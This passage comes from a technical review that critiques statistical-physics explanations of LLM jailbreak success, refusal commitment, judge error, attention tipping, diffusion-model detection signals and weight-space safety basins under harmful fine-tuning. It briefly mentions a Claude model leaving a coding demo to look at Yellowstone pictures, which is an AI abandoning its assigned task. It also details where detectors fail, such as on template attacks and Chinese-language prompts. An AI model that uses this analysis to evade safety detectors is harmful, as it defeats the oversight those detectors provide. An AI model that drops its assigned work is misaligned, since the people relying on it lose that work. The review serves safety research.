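The log-normal and power laws differ most for the hardest prompts. Under the log-normal law with the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 45 per cent of prompts have an unsafe rate below 1 in 100, 7.7 per cent below 1 in 1,000 and 0.3 per cent below 1 in 10,000. The share falls by a factor of 6 and then by a factor of 25, whereas under a power law both factors would be the same. The log-normal survival curve should therefore keep getting steeper on a log-log plot.

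The measured exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.89 between 30 and 3,000 attempts on the 7B model, with no sign of levelling off. With labels from a stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65, and the log-normal law fitted to those labels predicted a rise from 0.13 to 0.63. No single prompt made up more than half of the survival in this range, so one unusually hard prompt cannot explain the trend. The rise is good evidence against a fixed exponent for this attack. It also fits the earlier observation that power laws tend to underestimate success at large N.

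Biroli also fitted the log-normal law to a random half of the prompts and used it to predict the other half. With labels from the HarmBench classifier, or labels that required both judges to agree, the errors were between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta law. The log-normal law therefore meets one of the requirements for a physical explanation, which is to predict data not used in the fit.

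It is less clear how much this helps with prediction in practice. The fit used 30,000 responses per prompt, three times as many as the run it predicted, so it extrapolates from few variants to many, but not from a small dataset to a larger one. With that many responses, one could put each prompt's measured rate directly into (1 − q)^N, but Biroli's only baselines are the Beta law and a power law. The fitting method also matters. An earlier version of the fit, which dropped prompts with fewer than three unsafe responses, had larger errors than the Beta law on both models when both judges had to agree.

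The forecasts fail the requirement to beat a simpler model without physics, because a list of prompts with log-normal unsafe rates makes identical forecasts for M = 1. That model needs no landscape, and ln q could follow a bell curve whenever many small, independent features of a prompt each multiply its unsafe rate. The exponential barriers affect these forecasts only through their average, and they change the shape of the curve only when several responses share a variant.

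### Where the exponential comes from

Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential factor in their injected runs to a minimum unsafe rate that even the safest prompts keep. Biroli offers another explanation. A test set has a finite number of prompts, P, and its survival curve is the average of P exponentials. Once all the others have almost certainly produced an unsafe response, the prompt with the lowest unsafe rate, q_min, makes up nearly all the survival that remains:

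survival ≈ (1 − q_min)^N / P.

This is exponential whatever distribution the prompts came from. The crossover begins at about N = 1/q_min. It came at about 100 attempts in Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

Biroli tested the explanation by drawing random subsets of the 400 prompts. The larger the subset, the later its curve became exponential. This is expected if the hardest prompt in each subset determines when the crossover happens, because a larger subset usually contains a harder prompt. If all prompts shared a minimum rate, the crossover would stop getting later once the subsets contained prompts close to that minimum.

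The judge's mistakes contribute to q_min. A human check of 97 responses to the 20 hardest prompts, all flagged by Granite Guardian but not by the HarmBench classifier, found only 2 harmful. The crossover at 100 attempts therefore mostly reflects how often Granite Guardian wrongly flags refusals of those prompts. With the HarmBench classifier's labels, the exponential regime did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted law puts the crossover at about 20,000.

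Halder and colleagues tested a finite set of prompts with and without the injected text, and only the injected runs showed the exponential factor. This does not necessarily answer Biroli, because injection also raises the lowest unsafe rate in the set. Suppose the hardest of 400 prompts has an unsafe rate of 0.0001 without injection. Its exponential takes over only after about 10,000 attempts, so an experiment that stops at 1,000 would not reach it. If injection raises this prompt's rate to 0.01, the crossover moves to about 100 attempts, even though the wider population may still contain prompts with rates arbitrarily close to zero. The same reasoning applies to their two other observations, the nearly straight curve for GPT-4.5 Turbo and the shift in the edge of the distribution for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, because every finite sample has a hardest prompt.

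Biroli's explanation could account for these results, but nobody has shown that it does. The subset test used random noise, whereas Halder and colleagues injected texts from GCG and AutoDAN, which search for effective wording. Biroli states that such iterative attacks lie outside the trap model. The theorem requires every prompt to have at least some minimum unsafe rate, and a strong enough injection might well ensure that. The two explanations differ on what happens when researchers add prompts but keep the injection method fixed. The crossover would stay in place only if there is a true minimum rate.

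### Changing the temperature

Since the rival model of independent attempts allows any list of unsafe rates, it does not say how those rates change with temperature. The trap model does. Once α and the unsafe rate at T = 1 are known, the rate at another temperature T′ is

p(T′) = exp(−α(1 − 1/T′)) × p(1)^(1/T′).

For example, if a variant of a prompt has α = 1.81, the mean for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and an unsafe rate of 2 per cent at T = 1, the formula predicts unsafe rates of 0.24 per cent at T = 0.5 and 4.0 per cent at T = 1.5. If temperature also acted on α, which Biroli calls the pure Arrhenius version, the rates would be 0.04 and 7.4 per cent.

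Biroli sampled 100 prompts at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, using the same noise at each. At the four temperatures other than T = 1, predictions from the T = 1 data had 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than pure Arrhenius. The fitted means of α and ln β also stayed nearly constant. This is the model's best result, because the temperature formula could have failed and Biroli did not adjust it to the new data.

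It may not require a landscape, though. Suppose a response can be unsafe only if it opens by answering instead of refusing. If one token decides the opening, the softmax gives odds of exp(−Δ/T) for answering, where Δ is the gap between the two logits. Suppose also that a fixed share s of the responses with an answering opening turn out unsafe. When such openings are rare,

p ≈ s × exp(−Δ/T).

This is the trap formula, with α = −ln s and η = Δ. In this reading, the "barrier" is a logit gap at the start of the response, and s is the share of attempted answers that contain anything the judge considers harmful. For the mean α of 1.81, s would be 16 per cent. The landscape reading gives the same formula, so Biroli's fits cannot distinguish the two, but counting how responses open at each temperature could.

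Some evidence suggests that temperature has much of its effect at the opening of a response. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refuse when they always choose the most probable token, and sampled responses at T = 2. About 92 per cent were still coherent refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which nearly always opens refusals in the same way, 43 per cent of the samples departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those matched no known refusal opening, and the rest refused in different words.

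Independent tests of the temperature formula need many samples per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, but with only five random seeds each, too few to measure unsafe rates of a few per cent for individual prompts.

### Looking for the barrier inside the model

Biroli also looked for barriers in the activations, because a barrier height fitted to attack results is not an independent measurement. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, was applied to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any response. On prompts outside its training data, the probe explained 69 per cent of the variance in ln p between variants of the same prompt (R² = 0.69). In similar tests at each model's best layer, R² was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.76 for Llama, 0.40 for the base model and 0.19 for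 Gemma, where random error in the measured rates left much less to predict.

The probe shows that a variant's unsafe rate is largely set before the response begins. But the probe was trained to predict ln p, which defines the barrier, so it does not measure the barrier independently. It is also unsurprising that the state the probe reads contains this information, because the model computes the probabilities of its first token from that state. Howard and colleagues found that a similar linear readout predicts whether the model's most probable response will be a refusal. In each of their seven models, refused prompts scored higher than answered ones in more than 99 per cent of pairs. A simpler description would be that the model has already computed its tendency to refuse, and that the noise changes this tendency.

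Biroli's plot of two basins is even less informative. It gives equal weight to responses labelled safe and unsafe, then places the finished responses along a direction chosen to separate the two groups. Any working classifier will show two groups in such a plot. The plot contains no response moving from one group to the other, so it does not show a barrier that generation has to cross.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Biroli adjusted the noise to move the probe's reading by about one standard deviation while keeping the new noise as probable as the old. On 30 prompts at T = 1, the share of unsafe responses rose from 5.6 to 16.4 per cent in one direction and fell to 2.2 per cent in the other. Adjustments of similar size in random directions had almost no effect. The change in ln p was 0.93 per standard deviation, close to the 1.03 expected from the ordinary variation between variants.

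But two further measurements do not fit the idea that the probe measures a barrier height. Adding the probe's direction to the activations by the same natural amount should have changed ln p by about 1, but changed it by only 0.03. Much larger additions throughout the prompt and response raised the unsafe rate from 6.1 per cent to 25.3 per cent or lowered it to 1.1 per cent. So this direction has some effect of its own, but noise must change p mostly through other activations that vary with it.

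The other measurement concerns temperature. If an adjustment lowers the barrier by a fixed amount, its effect on ln p should be proportional to 1/T. The effect was 0.93 at T = 1, so it should rise to 1.86 at T = 0.5 and fall to 0.62 at T = 1.5. The measured values were 1.25 and 0.75, which are changes in the right direction but much smaller than predicted. The experiment used only 30 prompts and deserves repeating, since it tests the claims about barriers and temperature together. So far, Biroli has found activations that predict and influence refusals, but no independently measured quantity that behaves as η should.

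### What the judges counted as unsafe

All of these rates depend on automatic judges. On the same responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Granite Guardian flagged 4.4 per cent as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier 0.3 per cent. Switching from Granite Guardian to the HarmBench classifier raised the mean effective barrier from 3.07 to 6.53 for the same model. Biroli also labelled 500 responses by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting to match the full run, only 14 per cent of the responses Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79 per cent of those the HarmBench classifier flagged and 88 per cent of those both flagged.

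The judges also missed harmful responses. Of 96 audited responses that both had passed, 3 were harmful. Both judges passed about 3.8 million of the run's 4 million responses, so the same share would mean nearly 120,000 harmful responses that neither flagged, about four times as many as either judge caught. An estimate from three responses is very uncertain, but even the low end of its confidence interval would mean that the judges missed more than half of the harmful responses. So the HarmBench classifier's flags are mostly right, but its rates may be far too low.

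*Escaping Alignment* is not unusual in this respect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses to several attacks, using only responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only about 22 per cent of these responses harmful, and four other automatic judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection. In one comparison, repeated random variation had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false flags.

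The trap model's results are more secure in their general shape than in their exact numbers. The log-normal law fit better than the Beta law under all three sets of labels, and separate tests with character-level changes to the prompt and with 200 HarmBench prompts gave similar distributions. But all these tests used one 3-billion-parameter model, and tests on 100 to 400 prompts can miss departures from a bell curve in the far tail, which determines how many prompts survive a long attack. On the HarmBench prompts, average barriers also differed between categories of harm under Granite Guardian's labels, so the single bell curve there is partly a mixture of several.

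### No first token

The formula for p treats a whole response as one event and has no variable for token position, so it cannot represent how supplying the start of a harmful answer raises the unsafe rate. One could fit new values of α and β for each length of supplied text, but the model would not predict how they change with length.

The same is true of fine-tuning. Biroli has one set of fitted numbers for a base model and another for its safety-trained version, but no rule for how training gets from one to the other. The physical model doesn't imply that further training should remove refusals so quickly, or that the first few tokens should matter so much when it does.

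If the barrier is a logit gap at the opening of the response, it sits where safety fine-tuning changes the output distribution most, and researchers could measure it directly and track it through training. But because it would be an ordinary difference between two logits, Bouchaud's argument about the lowest energies of a glass would not apply, and its exponential distribution across variants would have to be explained by how the network responds to noise.

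## Sudden commitment while a response is generated

The spin-glass and trap models treat a response as a single event, so they leave out the fact that a few words near the start often determine how the whole response ends. Other models can address this because they describe the response as it is being written.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) defines a *critical window* as a short stretch of generation that settles some feature of the output. In one example, the first few tokens of a Llama chat model's response determine whether it refuses. In another, Anthropic's model Claude stopped writing code during a demonstration and began looking at pictures of Yellowstone.

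### Text as evidence

Li and colleagues treat the possible responses to a prompt as a mixture of populations, such as safe and unsafe. One can imagine choosing the population first and then drawing a response from it. A language model doesn't work in this order, but labelling every complete response safe or unsafe splits any distribution into such a mixture. The text written so far is then evidence about which population the response belongs to, and Bayes' rule gives

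odds of unsafe after the opening = odds before × P(opening | unsafe) / P(opening | safe).

Suppose 1 per cent of responses are unsafe, and a particular opening is 1,000 times more likely in an unsafe response than in a safe one. This opening raises the odds that a response will end unsafe from 1:99 to about 10:1, or a 91 per cent chance. One more word that is ten times more likely in unsafe responses raises the chance to 99 per cent. If half of all unsafe responses start with this opening, it begins only about one response in 180. The change is sudden because the opening is rare and informative, and no barrier is involved.

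The experiments with supplied openings show a similar pattern. When Qi and colleagues supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's odds of responding harmfully rose 48-fold. The next 35 tokens raised the odds less than twofold. These figures indicate that most of the commitment happens within the first five tokens, although they are averages over prompts and another model wrote the supplied answers.

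### Cutting a response back

Li and colleagues locate a critical window by removing the end of a finished response and having the same model complete it again many times. If they remove little, the feature of interest nearly always returns, and if they remove everything, it appears as often as it does in fresh responses. The critical window is the part of the response where the feature's frequency changes from the first level to the second.

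Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a cut erases one distinction but preserves another. Suppose the possible responses are refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers, and the experimenter cuts off the end of a harmful answer. If the cut is long enough that the remaining text could equally have come from a harmless or a harmful answer, but short enough that it could hardly have come from a refusal, the completed responses will be the usual mix of harmless and harmful answers.

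The exact statement uses the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If

TV(cut harmful answers, cut answers) ≤ ε and TV(cut answers, cut refusals) ≥ 1 − ε²,

then

TV(completed responses, all answers) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the total probability of refusals divided by that of answers. The proof takes about a page. Completing two sets of cut texts by the same procedure cannot make the sets easier to tell apart, which accounts for the first ε. Bayes' rule limits how often a completion strays into a refusal, which accounts for the rest. If no cut satisfies both conditions, the theorem promises nothing.

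W matters when unsafe responses are rare. Finding out when a response has become committed to being unsafe requires comparing unsafe responses with safe ones. At an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, W is 99 and the bound is 71ε. A guarantee to within 0.1 then requires that the two sets of cut texts overlap by no more than about two parts in a million. This condition is stricter than necessary here, since applying Bayes' rule directly shows that an overlap of one in a thousand is enough. In either case, the rarer unsafe responses are, the stronger the evidence a text must contain before it is committed.

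The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it also covers diffusion models, where adding noise replaces cutting. Li and colleagues stress that they need no statistical physics. Earlier theories of critical windows in image generators relied on physics calculations for simplified data, or on stochastic calculus. One used a method from the theory of phase transitions to calculate when a generator commits to one of two clusters of images. Such a calculation can be correct and useful, but observing commitment is not evidence of a phase transition, because commitment also occurs in systems where nobody has identified one.

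A response can pass through several critical windows, each of which narrows the possible endings. Li and colleagues represent these windows as a tree. It resembles the tree of basins in replica symmetry breaking but has a simpler origin, because texts that share an opening share a branch. Li and colleagues show that revealing the positions of a text in a different order produces a different tree. Anyone who finds a hierarchy among a model's responses would therefore have to rule out the order of writing as its cause before attributing it to spin-glass physics.

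### What the theory adds on jailbreaks

In their jailbreak example, Li and colleagues assume that safe responses always begin with some form of refusal. Safe and unsafe responses then have almost nothing in common after the first few tokens, so the critical window comes at the start. Recovery training adds safe responses that begin harmfully, which makes a harmful opening weaker evidence that the response will end unsafely. If this training reduces the factor of 1,000 in the example above to 20, the chance of an unsafe ending falls from 91 to 17 per cent.

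They regard this as a rigorous justification for recovery training, but the populations are defined by how responses end, so saying that more safe responses share the harmful opening is another way of saying that the model recovers more often. The theory does not predict how many recovery examples are needed, or whether the training helps against unfamiliar attacks. The early split is also an assumption of the example, so the example cannot explain why safety fine-tuning is shallow.

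The same likelihood ratio can help detect jailbreaks. Across five kinds of jailbreak, detectors based on it flagged jailbreak prompts at 5 to 10 times the rate of harmless ones.

The regeneration tests on language models concern other tasks. In the simplest test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct filled each of five blanks with one of two words. The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each chosen word appeared, which mainly confirms that the method works. In the larger tests, three models answered 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks. The experimenters cut each response at multiple points and had the model complete it 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of the same answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cutting points. On a set of mathematics problems, windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of responses from Llama,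 30.2 per cent from Phi-3 and 16.6 per cent from Qwen-2.5.

Responses with windows were also less accurate, by as much as 73 percentage points for Llama on one benchmark. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because an answer that starts with a probability above 0.5 cannot rise by more than 0.5 unless it first falls. Correct answers are often likely from the start and wrong ones unlikely, so wrong answers have more room for a jump.

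When a prompt has an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, the probability of an unsafe outcome likewise has to rise from 1 to 100 per cent during any unsafe response. The number of tokens this takes varies. In another example, Li and colleagues model a solver as a random walk that steps upwards with probability 0.5 + Δ if the solver is good and 0.5 − Δ if it is poor. With Δ = 0.1, each upward step multiplies the odds that the solver is good by only 1.5, and identifying a good solver takes on the order of 1/Δ², or 100, steps. This number does not depend on the length of the text, so even slow commitment looks sudden in a long enough response.

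### Regimes of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, looked for sudden changes in the activations instead of the text. They recorded the final-layer state of eight language models at the end of each sentence as the models reasoned through test questions. This gave about 9,800 trajectories and 40,000 steps between sentences. They reduced each state to 40 numbers, which keep about half of the variance, and fitted a switching dynamical model,

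x(next) = x + M x + b + noise,

where the matrix M, the offset b and the noise depend on a hidden regime. The regime can change after each sentence, with fixed probabilities.

The switching model fitted best with four regimes. On trajectories it was not fitted to, it explained 68 per cent of the variance in the next state, compared with 51 per cent for a single linear rule. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking a problem into parts, putting an answer together, exploring, and being stuck in a failing loop. These labels are more speculative than the predictions, because the fit produces only clusters of numbers.

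Carson and Reisizadeh found clusters in the steps from one sentence to the next, after subtracting what the linear rule predicted. They compare the clusters to a particle in a landscape with two valleys, but there the particle's positions form the clusters. Two clusters of steps don't require two valleys, since a person who alternates between short and long strides produces them even on flat ground. The data also pool several models and tasks, which may account for some of the clusters. The average trajectory has only about four steps, too few to show that a regime lasts a long time.

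A second experiment used longer trajectories of about 50 sentences. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reasoned about twelve misinformation themes while the experimenters inserted misleading prompts at chosen points. After each sentence, the experimenters measured how strongly the model affirmed the false claim. The scores clustered near 0 and 1, and a version with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted the final belief correctly in 88 per cent of cases for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma. Simpler models were correct in 52 to 68 per cent of cases according to the paper's table, but 62 to 78 per cent according to its text.

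This experiment is closer to a safety failure than the first, but neither involved refusals, and the change of belief here followed the inserted prompts. When Carson and Reisizadeh left the pushes corresponding to those prompts out of their simulations, the rapid shifts did not appear. A particle that escapes a valley through thermal noise needs no such push. A response to new text therefore explains the result at least as well as escape from a metastable state does.

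### When attention tips

A group at George Washington University derives sudden changes from attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. The model represents each token as a vector, and an attention head gives each earlier token a weight that grows exponentially with the dot product of its vector and the latest token's vector. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

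Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, analysed one attention head by itself. Let P, G and B be the vectors for the prompt, a good output and a bad output. After n good outputs, the head holds a weighted average of P and n copies of G, and it produces whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with that average. For a single prompt vector, the switch to bad output comes after about

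n\* = exp(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

good outputs. A delayed switch requires the prompt to favour good output, so that P·G is larger than P·B. It also requires G·B to be larger than G·G, which means that every good output favours bad output next.

For example, suppose the prompt favours good output by a margin of 0.5, each good output favours bad output by 0.1, and P·G is 1 larger than G·G. The prompt then has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of each good output, so its total pull towards good output is 1.36. Each good output adds 0.1 in the other direction, so the head switches to favouring bad output after 14 of them.

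Johnson and Huo call good output a metastable attractor. Good output does last for a while without being the final state, but the attention head leaves it without crossing a barrier or needing a random kick. The prompt and the vectors determine in advance when the switch happens, whereas a particle trapped in a valley is as likely to escape after a long wait as at the start. The formula agreed exactly with a numerical evaluation of the same head, which confirms the algebra but is not evidence about complete language models.

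The step to complete models came in 2026. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a single effective head stands in for the whole network, and average activations over six sample phrases stand in for the good and bad vectors. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, then derived a condition for any number of layers. Each layer adds what attention gathers to a copy of its input, so some of the prompt's content survives. The output tips when the prompt's share of the latest state falls to

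G·(B − G) / [P·(G − B) + G·(B − G)].

In the example above, this is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The number of layers changes how quickly the share falls. The formula for one head is a limiting case.

The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and the multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. When Huo and Johnson removed both from GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, it still fell into repetition, though with different words. In another test on GPT-2, they blocked attention between tokens at one layer at a time. This generally changed the pattern of repetition most at layers where attention was spread over many tokens.

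In the spin analogy, the token vectors are called spins and the spread of attention is called disorder. This disorder is the entropy of the attention weights that the network computes for one particular text. It differs from quenched disorder and does not imply a glassy landscape.

### Good, bad and safe

The February 2026 tests ran three prompts on each of six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula gave the right result in 16 of the 18 cases, while always guessing that bad output comes immediately would have been right in 13. The later rule correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases, across seven models with up to 12 billion parameters.

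These counts overstate the evidence. The prediction starts from the model's activations after one generated token, and the observed switch is the first point at which the same activations lie closer to the bad phrases. When tipping is immediate, the prediction and the observation are therefore nearly the same measurement. Comparing the predictions with the meaning of whole sentences, as was done for the six smaller models, is a more independent test.

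"Good" and "bad" in these tests also have little to do with refusals. A typical good output states that the Earth is round, and a typical bad one states that it is flat. The sentence-level test also counted off-topic and degenerate text as bad. The models come from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which have no safety fine-tuning. The activations and the meaning disagreed in two cases, both because of negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" lies close to the flat-Earth phrases. The same error could easily occur with refusals, which often name what they refuse.

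The condition looks doubtful for refusals. It would mean that each refusing phrase makes a harmful answer more likely, but a base model that starts with a refusal nearly always continues it. Lyu and colleagues did turn refusals harmful partway through, but they did so by inserting harmful text, which changes what the model is continuing.

Johnson and Huo suggest, but did not test, that safety fine-tuning could move the good and bad vectors far enough apart to prevent tipping on some prompts, and that a new prompt could bring tipping back. They also cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 53 per cent of 1,200 responses from ChatGPT-4o contained harmful content. Since that model's activations are not public, they could compare only general features of the results with their formula.

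### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with a response made entirely of blanks. At each step they predict every remaining blank at once and fill in those with the most confident predictions. Researchers can therefore watch the predictions for a position change before any word appears there, which makes the idea of movement through a landscape less metaphorical than for ordinary language models.

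Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, describe this movement with a safety energy gap,

ΔE = ln[P(final response is safe) / P(final response is harmful)].

The gap is the log-odds of a safe ending. It is 4.6 when the chance of an unsafe ending is 1 per cent, and −2.3 when it is 91 per cent. Zero has been treated as the boundary between a safe and a harmful basin of outputs, but it only marks the point where both endings are equally likely. A barrier would require an unlikely stretch between the two basins, and the gap does not measure that.

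The exact gap takes too much computation to calculate, so they estimate it from word lists. For each blank, they separately add up the probabilities of 36 refusal tokens, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and 32 compliance tokens, such as "sure" and "here". They then take the logarithm of the ratio of refusal to compliance probability and sum it over all the blanks, so "energy" in this work measures how probable the refusal words are relative to the compliance words.

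Earlier work had proved that generation in these models minimises a kinetic energy, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change. Bach and colleagues derive a minimum for it. If the estimated gap falls from +δ to −δ between times t₁ and t₂, then

kinetic energy ≥ 4δ² / [(t₂ − t₁) × m × s²],

where m is the largest number of blanks during that time and s is the greatest sensitivity of the log-ratio to a change in the predictions. Twice the gap requires at least four times the energy, and half the time requires at least twice as much.

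The bound concerns speed and holds with or without a barrier, just as a car that has to cover ten kilometres in five minutes must reach a certain speed whether or not there is a hill in the way.

The bound can also be very weak. For this log-ratio, s² is 1/R + 1/C, where R and C are the total probabilities of the refusal and compliance tokens at a blank. If both are 0.5, s² is 4. If both are 0.001, s² is 2,000 and the minimum energy is 500 times smaller. Bach and colleagues state that the sensitivity is large where both groups of words have substantial probability, but by this formula it is small there. The proof also doesn't account for the sum changing whenever the model fills in a blank and that position drops out.

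### What the energy signals detect

The detection results do not depend on the proof. Bach and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. Before the model produced any words, the ratio of refusal to compliance words distinguished direct harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 across three models. Other tables in the paper give 0.94 to 0.96 for the same signal.

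On template attacks, which place some text in the response before generation starts, the initial signal scored only 0.15 to 0.49. Scores below 0.5 mean that it often rated attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts. Two other signals track the predictions during generation. The first, how quickly the predictions move away from their starting point, scored 0.84 to 0.90 on template attacks against the LLaDA models. On Dream-7B, it missed one template attack, scoring 0.52, but the second signal, how quickly the gap falls, detected the same attack with a score of 0.98.

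All three signals together scored at least 0.83 on every attack, but combining them lowered the score for direct requests to LLaDA-8B from 0.94 to 0.83. Bach and colleagues also varied the strength and timing of two known attacks and found that the settings that escaped detection did not produce harmful content. They did not test attacks designed to avoid the detector.

LLaDA-8B still refused 73 per cent of the harmful requests when they were in Chinese, but the share that the combined detector caught fell from 78 per cent in English to 6 per cent. The detector missed these refusals because its word lists were in English. With a list derived from the model's Chinese predictions, the AUROC of the initial signal rose from 0.80 to 0.96, which shows that the model's tendency to refuse had been there all along, although the English words could not measure it.

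The result that looks most like a basin comes from attacks during generation. The gap partly recovered after interference at step 1, as a particle would roll back after a small push, but not after interference at step 8. However, the model fills in one word per step, so more words are fixed by step 8, and later predictions have to fit them. Ordinary conditioning on those words would produce the same difference.

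### Conditioning or escape

If a refusal is a metastable state, its chance of turning into a harmful answer should be the same at every token. If that chance were 0.001, for example, 18 per cent of refusals would turn within 200 tokens and 86 per cent within 2,000. If the model instead commits to a refusal by conditioning on the text it has already written, the risk should fall as the refusal goes on, because each refusing phrase is further evidence that the response will end safely.

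The data on refusal openings suggest that, for models that write one token at a time, sudden commitment is best described as ordinary conditioning. Adding "but I cannot" to the supplied opening "I apologize" cut base Llama's rate of harmful answers by a factor of seven, while a fixed chance per token would have left it almost unchanged.

The Bayesian description cannot explain why safety fine-tuning puts so much of the evidence into the first few words. Bayes' rule is an identity, like the Gibbs form of the softmax, so it holds equally for a model that commits within five tokens and one that takes five hundred. An explanation would have to come from studying how the model is trained.

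Metastability is more plausible where generation keeps returning to nearly the same situation. This happens in the repetition loops that Farid studied, where each round gives the model another chance to leave the loop. It might also happen in a diffusion model that could revise words it had already filled in, which could move back and forth between refusing and answering. The models that Bach and colleagues tested permanently fill in one word at each step, and in the main experiments they finish after 128 steps.

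## Basins, curvature and memory in the model's weights

A particle in a valley needs random kicks to escape. Training has similar noise, because each gradient step uses a small random batch of examples and so strays a little from the steepest way down. A safety-trained model could therefore be in a metastable state of weight space, a hollow in the training loss that further training leaves only by crossing a barrier. Researchers have found basins of weights around such models, but they define these basins by how often the model refuses, not by the loss, so the basins need not be hollows that hold the weights in place.

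### Refusals under random changes to the weights

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, step by step in random directions. They scaled each direction so that, in every layer, a move of size 1 was as large as that layer's weights. At each step, they had the model respond to 80 harmful prompts, always choosing the most probable token, and counted the refusals with a keyword search.

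The model kept refusing while its weights stayed close to their original values. Beyond a certain distance, its refusals collapsed almost at once, while its general ability declined gradually from the start. Peng and colleagues called the flat region a *safety basin* and found that it was wider in a larger model. To compare models, they averaged the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate in per cent) over moves of up to half the size of the weights. Llama-3-8B scored highest, followed by Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, although all four had attack success rates of 2.5 per cent or less before their weights were changed.

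Part of the steep edge comes from counting refusals rather than measuring their probability. In the earlier example, the model's log-odds of opening with a refusal are 3.89. If moving the weights lowers them steadily, a model that always picks the most probable token will refuse until the log-odds reach zero and answer from then on. The probabilities change smoothly, but the count of refusals stays constant and then drops abruptly.

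Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, confirm that the basin appears mainly when each response is scored as right or wrong, and that the landscape is smooth when scores are based on likelihood. They argue that the basin is still more than a side effect of the right-or-wrong threshold, because inside it the wording of an answer often changes while the answer stays correct. This is a fair point about how robust the behaviour is, but it does not show a wall in the training loss, which is one of the smooth functions.

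### Random, worst and harmful directions

Chen and colleagues also compared random directions with the most damaging ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99 per cent confidence that moving the weights a small fixed distance leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90 per cent of random directions. These basins grew with model size, and the landscape of a 0.5-billion-parameter model was still smooth. But when they used optimisation to find the worst direction, every model they show lost all the tested abilities at the smallest distance they tried.

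Real fine-tuning directions lay between these extremes. The path to the developer's own further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B looked much like a random direction. One epoch of training on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Ten steps on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

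In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar asymmetry in Llama-2-7B. They define the alignment direction as the chat model's weights minus the base model's. Safety survived large moves along this direction but only small ones along the directions of harmful fine-tuning, so they call the basin narrow. They penalised the part of each fine-tuning update that was at right angles to the alignment direction. When a fifth of 1,000 training examples were harmful, the share of harmful outputs fell from 46.8 to 6.0 per cent, and accuracy on the intended task dropped by only one point.

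They also report that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. The second figure is oddly high, because two independent random directions among 7 billion weights should have a cosine of roughly 0.00001. Nearly all directions, including harmless random ones, are almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, so being orthogonal to it does not make a direction harmful.

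The same geometry explains why measuring a basin with random changes reveals so little about fine-tuning. Suppose that 1,000 directions out of 7 billion matter for refusals. A random move then has about 1/7,000,000 of its squared length in those directions, which means its component along them is about 1/2,600 of its total length. A gradient step that lies entirely in those directions does the same damage with a move 2,600 times shorter. Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, but their proof applies to a smoothed model they constructed, not to the ordinary models in which they found the cliff.

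The edge of a safety basin is also not a barrier in the physical sense. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowers the loss on harmful answers. This loss should be lower beyond the edge, where such answers are more likely, so the weights move downhill as they cross and need no extra push. Peng and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning drags the model out of its safety basin largely restates the fact that the model stops refusing, because the basin is by definition the region where it refuses.

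### Barriers between trained networks

Researchers who study *mode connectivity* look for barriers in the loss itself, by measuring it along a path between two trained networks, A and B. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition for two networks with about the same loss L:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. If both networks have a loss of 1.0 and the worst mixture of their weights has a loss of 1.3, the barrier is 0.3.

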